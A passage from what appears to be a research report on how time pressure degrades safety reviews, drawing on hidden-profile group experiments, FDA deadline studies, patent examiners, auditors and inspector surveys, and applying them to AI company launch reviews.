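Days that look idle on a timesheet may also be necessary to a review. A test may run for a week without anyone working on it, particularly if the company caps how much testers can use the model. Reviewers may also be waiting for a developer to answer a question. Cutting these days would mean losing the test result or the developer's answer.

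The referees' deadline was also soft. Invited referees could decline, and referees had 28 days to report but took a median of 36, so more than half were late. Reviewers facing a launch date may not be able to take extra time.

One of Chetty and colleagues' measures of report quality was whether the editor followed the referee's recommendation. This would reveal careless reports that an editor could recognise, but not an error in the paper that both the referee and the editor missed. The experiment makes it unlikely that the shorter deadline led to obviously poor reports, but it provides less evidence about the slow, hidden faults that a safety review most needs to find.

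### Facts that only one member knows

A committee has to read the file and also combine what its members know. Stasser and Titus (1985) devised an experiment to study how well groups combine information. In their task, now called a hidden profile, each member's own information favours the wrong choice, and members can identify the right one only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

The version that Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, used has three people choosing which of two invented cholesterol drugs to market. Leaving out the neutral facts, which are the same in number for both drugs, the information looks like this:

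| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| On each member's sheet | 7 benefits, 4 problems | 4 benefits, 7 problems |
| On the three sheets combined | 9 benefits, 12 problems | 12 benefits, 9 problems |

All three members know the same six benefits of drug A and the same six problems of drug B. Every other fact is on only one member's sheet. A member who counts benefits and problems will therefore start by preferring A. The other two members know of eight more benefits and two more problems of B, and two more benefits and eight more problems of A, so she should switch to B once she has heard more than half of what only they know.

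A short discussion makes this unlikely. Suppose each member has a 60 percent chance of mentioning any given fact on their sheet. A fact that all three know then has a 94 percent chance of coming up, because any of them can raise it, while a fact that only one knows has a 60 percent chance. If less time halves each person's chance to 30 percent, the figures fall to 66 and 30 percent. On average, members hear enough to switch to B in the longer discussion but not in the shorter one. After the shorter discussion they may still be confident, because most of what they heard confirmed what they had read.

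On a safety committee, the shared information would often be what is in the developer's summary. Information that only one member has might be a security engineer's doubt about a monitoring system or a biologist's view that a test was too easy.

Groups do badly at this task even without a deadline. In a meta-analysis of 65 studies from 25 years, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that hidden-profile groups were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups decided better when they brought up a larger share of the facts that only one member held.

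Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if members exchanged all the relevant information, because people judge new facts in light of the choice they already prefer. More time for discussion therefore cannot fully correct a first impression created by a one-sided summary.

### Groups in a hurry

The first results on hidden profiles and time pressure were contradictory. Kelly and Karau (1999) told some three-person groups to choose between two drugs as quickly as possible and others to take as long as they needed. Hurrying helped groups that leaned towards the right drug and hurt groups that leaned mildly towards the wrong one. Among groups that leaned strongly towards the wrong drug, the hurried ones did slightly better, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Karau's *Group interaction and group decision-making* reports nearly the opposite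 result from a similar experiment. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when members began with a strong consensus for the wrong drug.

Kelly and Karau explain such mixed results by proposing that pressure narrows people's attention to whatever stands out most. This helps if the facts that stand out most are the important ones. But, as Bowman notes, the theory doesn't reliably predict which facts will stand out to a group, so it can be made to fit either result afterwards.

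Bowman also identified problems with the 1999 experiment. The hurried groups had not felt very hurried. Their instructions had put more emphasis on getting the answer right and had told them to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful. Bowman ran a new experiment with 354 communication students in 118 groups, all of whom started with information that strongly favoured the wrong drug. A correct answer gave a group the chance to win $60 in a lottery, but half the groups got a stopwatch and qualified only if they were among the fastest to answer correctly.

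Some groups had to discuss the drugs from memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some had sheets that underlined the facts only they knew. The table shows how many groups chose the better drug.

| During the discussion, members had | Prize for speed and accuracy | Prize for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memory | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Their fact sheets | 7 of 30 (23%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
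| Fact sheets with their unique facts underlined | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Overall, 27 percent of the hurried groups and 45 percent of the unhurried ones chose correctly. The hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, and the others for about twelve. The experiment had no deadline, but a reward for speed was enough to make people end the discussion while they were still wrong. This suggests that a company that values fast launches could weaken its reviews without shortening any official review period.

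The top two rows of the table are the most useful for a review body. Groups that had both extra time and the fact sheets did about twice as well as the others. Having only one of the two made almost no difference compared with working from memory in a hurry. If this pattern is real, a company that gives its reviewers all the transcripts but only two days, or three weeks but only a slide deck, may improve their review very little.

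The pattern is less certain than the overall effect of hurrying. In Bowman's analysis, the effect of time did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and two of them had only 14 to 16 hurried groups and a similar number of unhurried ones. The version Bowman later published with Wittenbaum, *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), does report that unhurried groups did better particularly when they had access to the information. It also reports that groups working from memory favoured shared facts in discussion, while groups with their sheets favoured unique ones, especially when they had time.

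Underlining the unique facts was an easy way to offset time pressure. Hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones. A review body could do something similar by asking each member, before the meeting, to list what they know that the others probably don't.

Time pressure doesn't harm every group. Among the earlier studies that Bowman reviews, one found that mock juries followed similar decision-making processes under different time limits, and another found that product development teams under time pressure did not make worse products. People who sat during a meeting talked for longer than people who stood, but did not make better decisions.

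Time pressure may also harm some groups more than others. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) reports an experiment with 142 four-person teams in which time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams. As pressure rose, members of the mixed teams withdrew more from the group, so the teams benefited less from working through one another's information. If differences in expertise have a similar effect, which the experiment did not test, a committee with members from many departments would be harmed most by a rushed meeting.

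All of these group studies simplify the work of an expert board. Bowman's students had a problem with a right answer, all the facts were in the room, and each sheet listed the benefits and problems separately. A safety committee often has to work out whether a fact is good or bad news, and the most important fact may be one that nobody has. These differences probably make time more valuable to a real committee. But colleagues on a board usually know one another's areas of expertise, and in earlier experiments groups with that knowledge shared more of their unique facts. A board can also postpone a decision or send for more information. Still, Larson and colleagues found the same preference for shared facts in medical teams, so experience does not fully protect against it.

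### Disagreement before and during the meeting

Disagreement within a group can partly make up for information its members fail to share. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates, again with the best choice hidden. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate before the discussion hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with disagreement did significantly better, even if no member initially preferred the best candidate, and better still if at least one member did.

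So a dissenter can be useful even when wrong. People who disagree have to explain themselves, which brings up facts that the others haven't seen, whereas three people who agree have little reason to go through the evidence. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit to more intense and less one-sided discussion. A committee has to allow time for that discussion to get the benefit. In Bowman's experiment, members of the unhurried groups and of the groups with underlined facts found it harder to agree, but these groups chose the right drug more often. A chair may therefore be wrong to treat quick agreement as a sign of a strong case.

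If nobody disagrees, a committee can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal friction. Based on similar experiments, it adds that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is better hidden. So the technique may be least helpful to a committee whose members have all read the same reassuring summary.

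Assigned criticism also seems to be weaker than sincere criticism. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who held a minority view with people assigned to argue for one. The real dissenters stimulated more original thinking in their groups than the devil's advocates did. Group members may have found it easier to discount an argument when they knew the speaker was playing a part. The experiment measured the ideas people produced, not whether a committee made the right decision, so it provides only indirect evidence about safety reviews.

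It does suggest that appointing a critic doesn't make up for members being afraid to object. An easier and probably better precaution is to have members write down their own judgements before they hear anyone else's, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did with their concerns. This preserves any disagreement, but members need the file early enough to form their own views.

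## Regulators, examiners and auditors whose time was cut

The students who chose between two invented drugs had little to lose by choosing wrongly. Evidence on professionals whose mistakes have consequences comes mostly from natural experiments, in which researchers study a change made for other reasons, such as a new deadline. Drug regulators, patent examiners, company auditors and restaurant inspectors have all had more time for some cases than for others, while their legal powers stayed the same. Because nobody assigned the cases at random, hurried decisions may have turned out worse only because the hurried cases were harder.

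### The drug-review clocks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Before 1992 it had no deadline, and critics complained that it took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies began to pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA accepted target times. At first it had 12 months from the submission of an application for a standard drug and 6 for a "priority" drug, one that significantly improves on existing treatments. When Congress renewed the act in 1997, the target for standard drugs fell to 10 months.

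The FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs on time. No law requires this, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but average review times still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The pressure was financial, because missing the targets risked tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*).

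The FDA kept its full power to refuse applications when it worked under deadlines. Rejecting an application also meets the deadline, and often just sends the work back to the company. Janet Woodcock, then the agency's drug chief, cited the power to refuse when she answered critics in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*: "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." The deadlines are therefore a good test of whether reviewers who are short of time refuse or approve.

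### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the FDA's review deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before the deadline with other new drugs, and counted how many were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black-box" warning, a prominent label warning about a serious side effect. This happened to 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others.

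The FDA replied that it could not replicate these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near the deadline is normal and is weak evidence of haste. But Carpenter and his co-authors put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides must have counted differently.

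Carpenter then admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, said that the FDA had missed many too, and released his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, severe problems affected 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5 percent of the 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three but did not change the study's conclusion.

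Those percentages are about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The small counts also explain why a dispute over a few warnings mattered so much.

The 2012 follow-up covers more years. Using 1,034 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950, Carpenter and colleagues estimated, for each month of a review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months and in the tenth month when it was 10 months. No such peak existed before 1993. The peak moved with the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

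Carpenter and colleagues then compared the later safety of 337 drugs. They counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the last two months before its deadline, and they adjusted for the disease treated, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Because withdrawals are rare, the withdrawal figure is very imprecise, and the true ratio could be as low as 1.5 or as high as about 30.

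A drug that later needs a warning may still have deserved FDA approval. Reviewers also settle the drug's label, usually at the end of the process. The label tells doctors about doses, risks and which patients should not take the drug. A hurried reviewer might rightly approve a drug but leave out a warning that another month of work would have produced. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that much of the damage happens during labeling. They also found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were significantly less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Approvals close to the deadline seemed less likely than other approvals to have had a committee review, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

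If they are right, the FDA's deadlines cut deliberation more than testing. A drug company finishes its clinical trials before the clock starts, so the reviewers mainly lose time for consulting, arguing and writing. A safety committee at an AI company is in a similar position if it gets the test results just before a launch. But the company's testers may still be running tests at that point, and a deadline then cuts both testing and deliberation.

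### Whether difficult drugs reach the deadline more often

A drug with clean trial results may be approved early. If the data contain something odd, the reviewers ask questions and wait for answers, and the review runs until the deadline. Such a drug is more likely to cause problems after approval, however carefully the FDA reviews it. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore look worse than others even if haste did no harm.

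The sorting would have to be strong, but not absurdly so, as an invented example shows. Suppose difficult drugs have a 20 percent chance of a severe problem and easy drugs 3 percent, regardless of how long the review lasts. If 70 percent of near-deadline drugs were difficult, but only 12 percent of the others, the two groups would have problem rates of about 15 and 5 percent, as in the corrected 2008 figures.

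Carpenter and colleagues answer part of this objection by adjusting for priority status and the number of earlier treatments. These capture some of what makes a drug hard to judge, but not a worrying pattern in one trial that only the reviewers saw. They also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that the FDA had approved after reviews of similar length before it had deadlines, and the result held. But reviews in that earlier period took nearly three years on average, so a drug approved in one year may have been unusually easy to judge.

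*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed a partly overlapping set of 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. According to Healio (2017), about 24 percent were approved near the deadline, and there were 3 withdrawals, 61 black-box warnings and 59 other safety communications. Near-deadline drugs had 1.9 times the rate of these events, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1.

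Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of other drugs, though a higher rate would be expected if short reviews were dangerous in themselves. Reviewers probably finish quickly when a drug raises few concerns. The same sorting complicates the deadline result. A priority drug approved just before the FDA's six-month deadline counts as both a short review and a near-deadline approval, and the lower rate associated with the first roughly cancels out the higher rate associated with the second.

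Sorting and haste can both contribute, because a deadline only shortens reviews that would otherwise have run longer. If those are mostly reviews of difficult drugs, the deadline cuts time where reviewers most need it. Comparing near-deadline drugs with other drugs still can't show whether more months of review would have uncovered the problem. To find that out, researchers need a source of time pressure that doesn't depend on how difficult the drug is to review.

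### December, month-ends and holidays

Calendar deadlines are similar to a cut in regulators' time. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea over more than 30 years. Regulators granted 18.6 percent of all approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. They also approved 45 to 50 percent more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either the first or second ten days. Approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the three Asian countries before Lunar New Year, but did not rise before these holidays elsewhere.

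No formal target explains the pattern, because the countries have different review deadlines and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in these busy periods also had more reports of adverse effects. After adjusting for disease and year, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports in both the United States and Europe. The American estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the European one easily meets it. Approval in the last ten days of a month was associated with a similar increase in the United States and a smaller one in Europe.

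Drugs approved in December do not appear to have been harder cases that the regulator saved for the end of the year. They were no more chemically novel than other drugs, were no more likely to be the first to act on a new biological target, and had not been under review for unusually long. It also does not seem that companies caused the problem by timing their applications to get a tired reviewer. Standard applications that arrive in February and priority applications that arrive in June are due in December, and Cohen and colleagues found that drugs with those due dates had no more adverse effects than others. The increase in adverse effects was linked to the month in which the FDA actually approved the drug.

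The effect also grew with the workload. In years when regulators left an unusually large share of their approvals until December, the drugs approved that month later had more adverse reports on average. In the United States, a nine-percentage-point increase in December's share was associated with about 10 percent more reports per drug.

The measure of harm is weaker than the design, because doctors, patients and companies send in reports voluntarily, and a widely used drug draws more reports than a rarely used one with the same risk. Adjusting for how widely Americans used each drug did not change the result. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but they assume that the drug caused every reported death. Carpenter and colleagues warn that nobody can be certain that a drug caused a given death, so the estimate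 is best read as a sign that the harm could be large.

The study makes it much less convincing that sorting explains the whole deadline effect. It also suggests that reviewers can hurry even when no one above them sets a deadline, as the students' prize for speed did.

### Studies that found no loss of safety

Berndt and colleagues (2005) and Grabowski and Wang (2008) found no overall loss of safety in new drugs as reviews got faster. Cohen and colleagues also cite two publications, from 2008 and 2017, that challenge how robust the original deadline result is. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, co-wrote both.

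The act brought the FDA money as well as deadlines. Its drug-review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and by 2008 fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs. More reviewers may have improved the average decision even while the deadlines made last-minute decisions worse. A comparison of drugs from before and after the act measures both changes together. Congress can use it to judge whether the act was worthwhile overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cutting reviewers' time without giving them more money or staff.

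The problem would also be hard to detect in a before-and-after comparison. In the corrected 2008 figures, about 8 percent of all 314 drugs had severe problems. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, the figure would have been 5 percent. That difference of three percentage points is easy to miss among a few hundred drugs, particularly in a study that counts only withdrawals.

Canada's record shows how a steady rate of drug withdrawals can mislead. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that the country withdrew about 4.2 percent of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, with no difference between five-year periods. From roughly the middle of that time to a little after its end, reports of adverse reactions rose by 799 percent while prescriptions rose by 107 percent. If regulators had become much better at spotting dangerous drugs after approval, withdrawals should have gone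 up. Withdrawals might have stayed level because reviews before approval became less strict, or because reviews and later monitoring both stayed the same. Choosing between these explanations would require the Canadian health ministry's internal documents.

These measures of safety leave out the benefits of faster approval. Patients get useful drugs sooner, and an overcautious regulator can do harm by waiting. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. That would be a reason to keep the deadlines, but the hurried reviews would still be worse than the others.

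### Patent examiners after a promotion

The drug studies include only drugs that the FDA approved, so they can't show whether hurried reviewers also refused more drugs. Patent records include refusals, which makes them more direct evidence of what reviewers do when they have too little time.

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. Frakes and Wasserman put the average time for the whole review at 19 hours per application. The office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so the default is to grant the patent unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding an earlier, similar invention has little basis for refusal.

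Patent examiners get less time per application as they move up the pay scale. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 percent, which is only two or three hours on a 19-hour application, and examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, the same person examined applications less thoroughly and granted more of them.

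Frakes and Wasserman found that the extra patents were of below-average quality. This makes it more likely that examiners were granting applications they would have rejected with more time. The other possibility was that junior examiners may reject too many good applications, in which case a higher grant rate after promotion could be an improvement.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in data on 1.4 million applications, examiners near the top of the seniority scale had a grant rate 29 percent higher than those near the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination times would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This estimate is an extrapolation for junior examiners, but not for senior ones, who would get about as much time as junior examiners already have.

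Experience is the best rival explanation. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showed in earlier work, summarised by Written Description (2014), that more experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not just because the strict ones leave. Following the same examiners over time rules out differences between those who stay and those who leave. It doesn't fully rule out experience, because an examiner has read many more applications by the tenth promotion than by the first. But experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops on the day of the promotion, so a change in behaviour at that point is more likely to come from the lost hours. A promotion may also bring lighter supervision, which would also lead examiners to grant more patents.

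Frakes and Wasserman proposed longer examinations and a new fee schedule, because the existing one gave the Patent Office a financial incentive to grant patents when its income fell short. They also wanted to limit how often an applicant can file again for the same invention. If applicants can keep refiling, an examiner's refusal is not final, and each new filing takes time from other applications.

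### Auditors with an earlier filing date

American public companies must file an annual report that includes audited accounts. In the early 2000s the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, cut the filing deadline for larger companies from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the very largest. Many auditors therefore had less time to finish their work, though their duties and powers stayed the same.

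Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, used the quality of reported earnings as a sign of audit quality. Earnings quality fell after the deadline changed, but only at companies where the new deadline shortened the time between year-end and the auditor's report.

The new deadline had no effect on companies whose audits were already quick enough, which makes the result more convincing. Both groups faced the same economy and were formally subject to the same deadline, so a general change in accounting that lowered earnings quality should have affected both. The result also fits the experiment on journal referees, whose shorter deadline apparently removed only waiting time.

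Among the companies subject to the new deadlines, the effect was stronger at the smaller ones, and it was stronger after the first change than after the second. Large companies may have had better records and more staff to help the auditors. The second effect may have been weaker because auditors had learned to start earlier, which would be encouraging for any review body facing a permanent cut. It may also have been weaker because the companies that had to file even sooner the second time were the ones best able to cope.

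*Unexpected Consequences* points out that regulations in 2003 and 2004 both shortened the deadlines and increased the hours an audit needed. Companies that had to speed up may also have had the most extra work, so the added workload could explain part of the fall in quality.

The strain also spread to companies with no new deadline. Audit firms had limited staff, so when many clients suddenly needed faster audits, the other clients' audits suffered. A rushed launch could cause similar damage at an AI company that uses one team for several reviews. The team might review the urgent model adequately only by neglecting a model already in internal use, and anyone who checked only the urgent model's file would miss this.

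### Food inspectors at the end of the day

Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied a smaller, more ordinary kind of time pressure in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2019), using records of thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors visited several kitchens a day and cited each violation. Nobody had cut the time for a visit, but inspectors reached some kitchens fresh and others at the end of a long shift.

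The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors were likely to cite 3.2 percent fewer violations with each further inspection of the day. If that decline compounds, the fifth kitchen gets about 12 percent fewer citations than it would have if inspected first. Citations also fell by about 5.1 percent when a visit might keep the inspector at work past the usual time. The inspectors' checklist and their power to cite violations stayed the same all day.

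Citations might decline because inspectors visit the worst kitchens first, not because they get tired, but that doesn't easily explain the extra drop when a visit is likely to run late. Citations are also only a proxy for accuracy, because a tired inspector could be skipping trivial faults. But a kitchen's hygiene doesn't depend on the inspector's schedule, so if the standard changes with the schedule, it must be wrong at least some of the time.

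Ibanez and Toffel also found that after inspecting a kitchen with poor or worsening compliance, inspectors cited more violations at the next, unrelated establishment. A safety committee may similarly look harder at a model after finding a serious fault in the previous one, and less hard after a long run of clean files.

### How large the effects are

The drug deadlines have the largest estimated effects. The odds of a later black-box warning roughly triple and the odds of a withdrawal rise about sevenfold, though both estimates rest on few events. Downing and colleagues use a broader measure and find an increase nearer to double. Cohen and colleagues, with thousands of approvals, find about a fifth more adverse reports. The grant rate for senior patent examiners is somewhat more than a quarter higher, and food inspectors issue a few percent fewer citations with each successive visit.

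The smaller estimates mostly come from the larger datasets. This may be partly chance, since a small study of a rare event reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so it is sensible to treat the sevenfold figure as an upper guess. The studies also measure different outcomes. A fifth more adverse reports across all drugs approved in December could involve more harm than three times the odds of a warning on the few drugs approved near a deadline.

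None of the drug studies measured how many hours were lost when a review was rushed. They compare decisions made under more and less pressure, so nobody can use them to predict what happens when a review is cut from three weeks to one. The patent figures come closest, because they link a known cut in hours to a change in decisions. They suggest that even a modest cut can affect decisions when reviewers already have little spare time and the default is approval.

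In each of these fields, reviewers could refuse approval when they were rushed, but they did not reliably do so. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers who lack the information to decide well are more comfortable approving. An approval immediately counts as output and pleases companies and patient groups, while a refusal brings immediate complaints and nobody sees the harm it prevented.

### What differs at an AI company

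A review body at an AI company may never learn from its own results that pressure is making its reviews worse. Drug regulators and patent examiners make enough decisions for researchers to find a pattern in them, but an AI company may make only a handful of major release decisions a year. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 15 percent against 5 percent, a researcher would need about 140 hurried reviews and 140 unhurried ones, which would take 28 years at ten reviews a year. Harm may also take a long time to appear. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* gives a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first safety event, among the drugs in Downing and colleagues' data that had one. An AI company will usually have replaced a model well before then.

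Safety reviews at AI companies also have no statutory deadline. The FDA's targets are public, they apply to every drug of the same type, and a company can't shorten them for a product it is keen to sell. At an AI company, management usually sets the launch date. It can give a worrying model more time than any regulator's deadline would, and OpenAI has held models back. But it can also give the least time to the most valuable model, which may be the most capable and so the most dangerous. The sorting problem could then be the reverse of the FDA's, with reviews most rushed where the stakes are highest, for reasons unrelated to how long the reviewers need.

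AI companies also pay their internal reviewers and control outside evaluators' access. This differs only partly from auditing and drug review, because companies choose and pay their auditors, and drug makers' fees help fund the FDA. But a drug company can't dismiss an FDA reviewer or decline to invite the agency back. Hurried reviewers at an AI company have at least as much reason to approve as FDA reviewers do, and less protection if they refuse.

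Of these groups, auditors are in the position most similar to an AI company's safety team. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend corrections once the client had announced its results. A safety team might hesitate in the same way after the company has announced a launch. The effect disappeared when the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, took an active part in accounting questions and contacted the auditors itself, which the paper says most audit committees don't do.

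## What reviewers themselves report

The studies of drug regulators, patent examiners and auditors infer haste from dates, grant rates and later failures. Reviewers can also say directly whether they had enough time, whether anyone pressed them to approve, and which steps they skipped. Their answers can reveal checks that were recorded as complete but never done. But people misjudge their own work, and those with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

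### Drug reviewers and the six-month target

In 2002 the US health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff who review new drugs. The head of the agency's drug centre had asked for the inquiry. The survey was anonymous and online, and 401 of an estimated 846 eligible staff (47 percent) replied. About two thirds of the respondents were primary reviewers, who do most of the work on an application.

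HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003) reports that 58 percent of respondents considered six months too short to review a priority drug, and 25 percent considered ten months too short for a standard one. According to the *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, the question was whether staff had enough time "to conduct an in-depth, science-based review". A reviewer could answer no and still think that the FDA had made the right decision. Indeed, 64 percent were confident in the agency's decisions about drug safety, and reviewers said in interviews that they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the targets.

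The gap between 58 and 25 percent is more informative than either figure because general discontent can't easily explain it. Unhappy staff might call any deadline too short, but more than twice as many people in the same group objected to the shorter deadline as to the longer one.

Managers also said that the targets could discourage them from calling an advisory committee meeting, which takes about two months to plan and hold and is hard to fit into a six-month review. The inspector general estimated that 15 of the 25 priority drugs approved in 1998 had gone to a committee, compared with 3 of the 10 approved in 2001. Those numbers are small, but they agree with Carpenter and colleagues' finding that the FDA consulted committees less often once it had deadlines.

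### Objections that stay out of the file

The survey also asked staff whether anyone had ever pressured them to approve a drug, or to recommend approval, "despite reservations about the safety, efficacy, or quality of the drug". Eighteen percent said yes. Twenty-one percent said that their work environment allowed little or no expression of differing scientific opinions. The drug centre ran a separate survey, to which 136 of 188 randomly chosen reviewers replied. A third of those who replied did not feel comfortable expressing such opinions.

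Very little of this reached the official record. The inspector general's staff reviewed the files of all 15 drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2001 and found one documented disagreement. Someone who read only the files would have concluded that the reviewers almost always agreed.

Part of the difference has innocent explanations. The question about pressure covered a reviewer's whole time at the agency, while the files covered one year. Colleagues also settle many disagreements by talking, and a supervisor's honest counterargument can feel like pressure to the person who loses. But these don't explain why a third of reviewers were uncomfortable about speaking up. The inspector general suggested that some kept quiet for fear of slowing the review, and noted that the FDA's dispute procedure had no timetable. If so, a deadline can reduce reviewers' freedom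 to deliberate even if nobody tells them to keep quiet.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked the drug centre's staff the same question in 2006. UCS (2019) reports that 19 percent said yes, almost the same as in the official survey, and presents this as a sign that the two surveys were consistent. That support is weakened by the response rate of 17 percent (219 of 1,306 employees). If aggrieved staff were more likely to reply to both surveys, the two results could match and both be too high.

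### Auditors' shortcuts

For decades, accounting researchers have asked auditors about their own misconduct. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, collected data from practising auditors on time budgets, the hours a firm allows for a piece of work. They looked at "dysfunctional behaviour", which includes skipping or skimping on audit steps and leaving hours off the timesheet. This behaviour became sharply more frequent as auditors came to see their budgets as nearly unattainable. Pierce and Sweeney, who later studied Irish auditors, describe the 1996 study as the largest of its kind outside the United States and say it found high levels of such behaviour.

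A sharp rise suggests that the first cut in time may do little damage, while a later cut of the same size may do a lot. Otley and Pierce also found that the fees clients expected to pay and how much senior auditors took part significantly influenced whether budgets seemed attainable.

*A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996) linked irregular auditing among newly qualified accountants in the UK to perceived time budget pressure, but also to a belief that the firm accepted shortcuts and to work that seemed unimportant. If accountants believe their firm accepts shortcuts, giving them more hours might not stop the shortcuts.

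*Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed descriptions. One junior auditor couldn't get the documents for a randomly chosen sample of transactions, so the team drew another sample in the hope that its documents would arrive faster. This defeats the purpose of random selection, because missing documents may be a sign of the problem the auditor is looking for. Yet the finished file would show a random sample with complete documentation. On another audit, a junior staff member later admitted to recording inquiries that never took place. A third respondent said that towards the end of a job the question "does this work" gave way to "how can I document that this works".

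The equivalent in an AI safety review might be rerunning a test until the model passes and reporting only the last run. Readers of the report couldn't detect this unless the company kept a log of every run.

Auditors tend to think their shortcuts are harmless. *Perceived Adverse Consequences of Quality Threatening Behaviour in Audit Firms* reports interviews with 25 senior auditors at four of the five largest firms in Ireland in 2000. The auditors saw few consequences for themselves, their firms or the profession, partly because shortcuts are hard to detect and partly because, they said, a conscientious auditor never takes one in an area of any significance. The second reason is hard to accept, because an auditor who skips a check doesn't know what it would have found and so can't be sure the area was insignificant.

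Auditors' timesheets are unreliable too. *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* (2006) uses interviews with partners and senior auditors at the four largest firms to examine why staff falsify their time records. It describes under-reporting as a way of coping with tight budgets. If a job takes 60 hours and the auditor records 50 to stay within budget, the firm has evidence that 50 hours is enough and may allow 50 again next year. Safety testers who work through a weekend to meet a launch date, and don't record it, could likewise lead management to think the review window was long enough.

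### Sixty hours a week

A review body can also lose time because its members have too much other work. In late 2013, Persellin and colleagues emailed a survey to 6,123 accounting graduates of three American universities. Twenty-two percent completed it, and 776 of those had worked as auditors. Most of the auditors were junior or senior staff at the four largest firms, and only 12 were partners.

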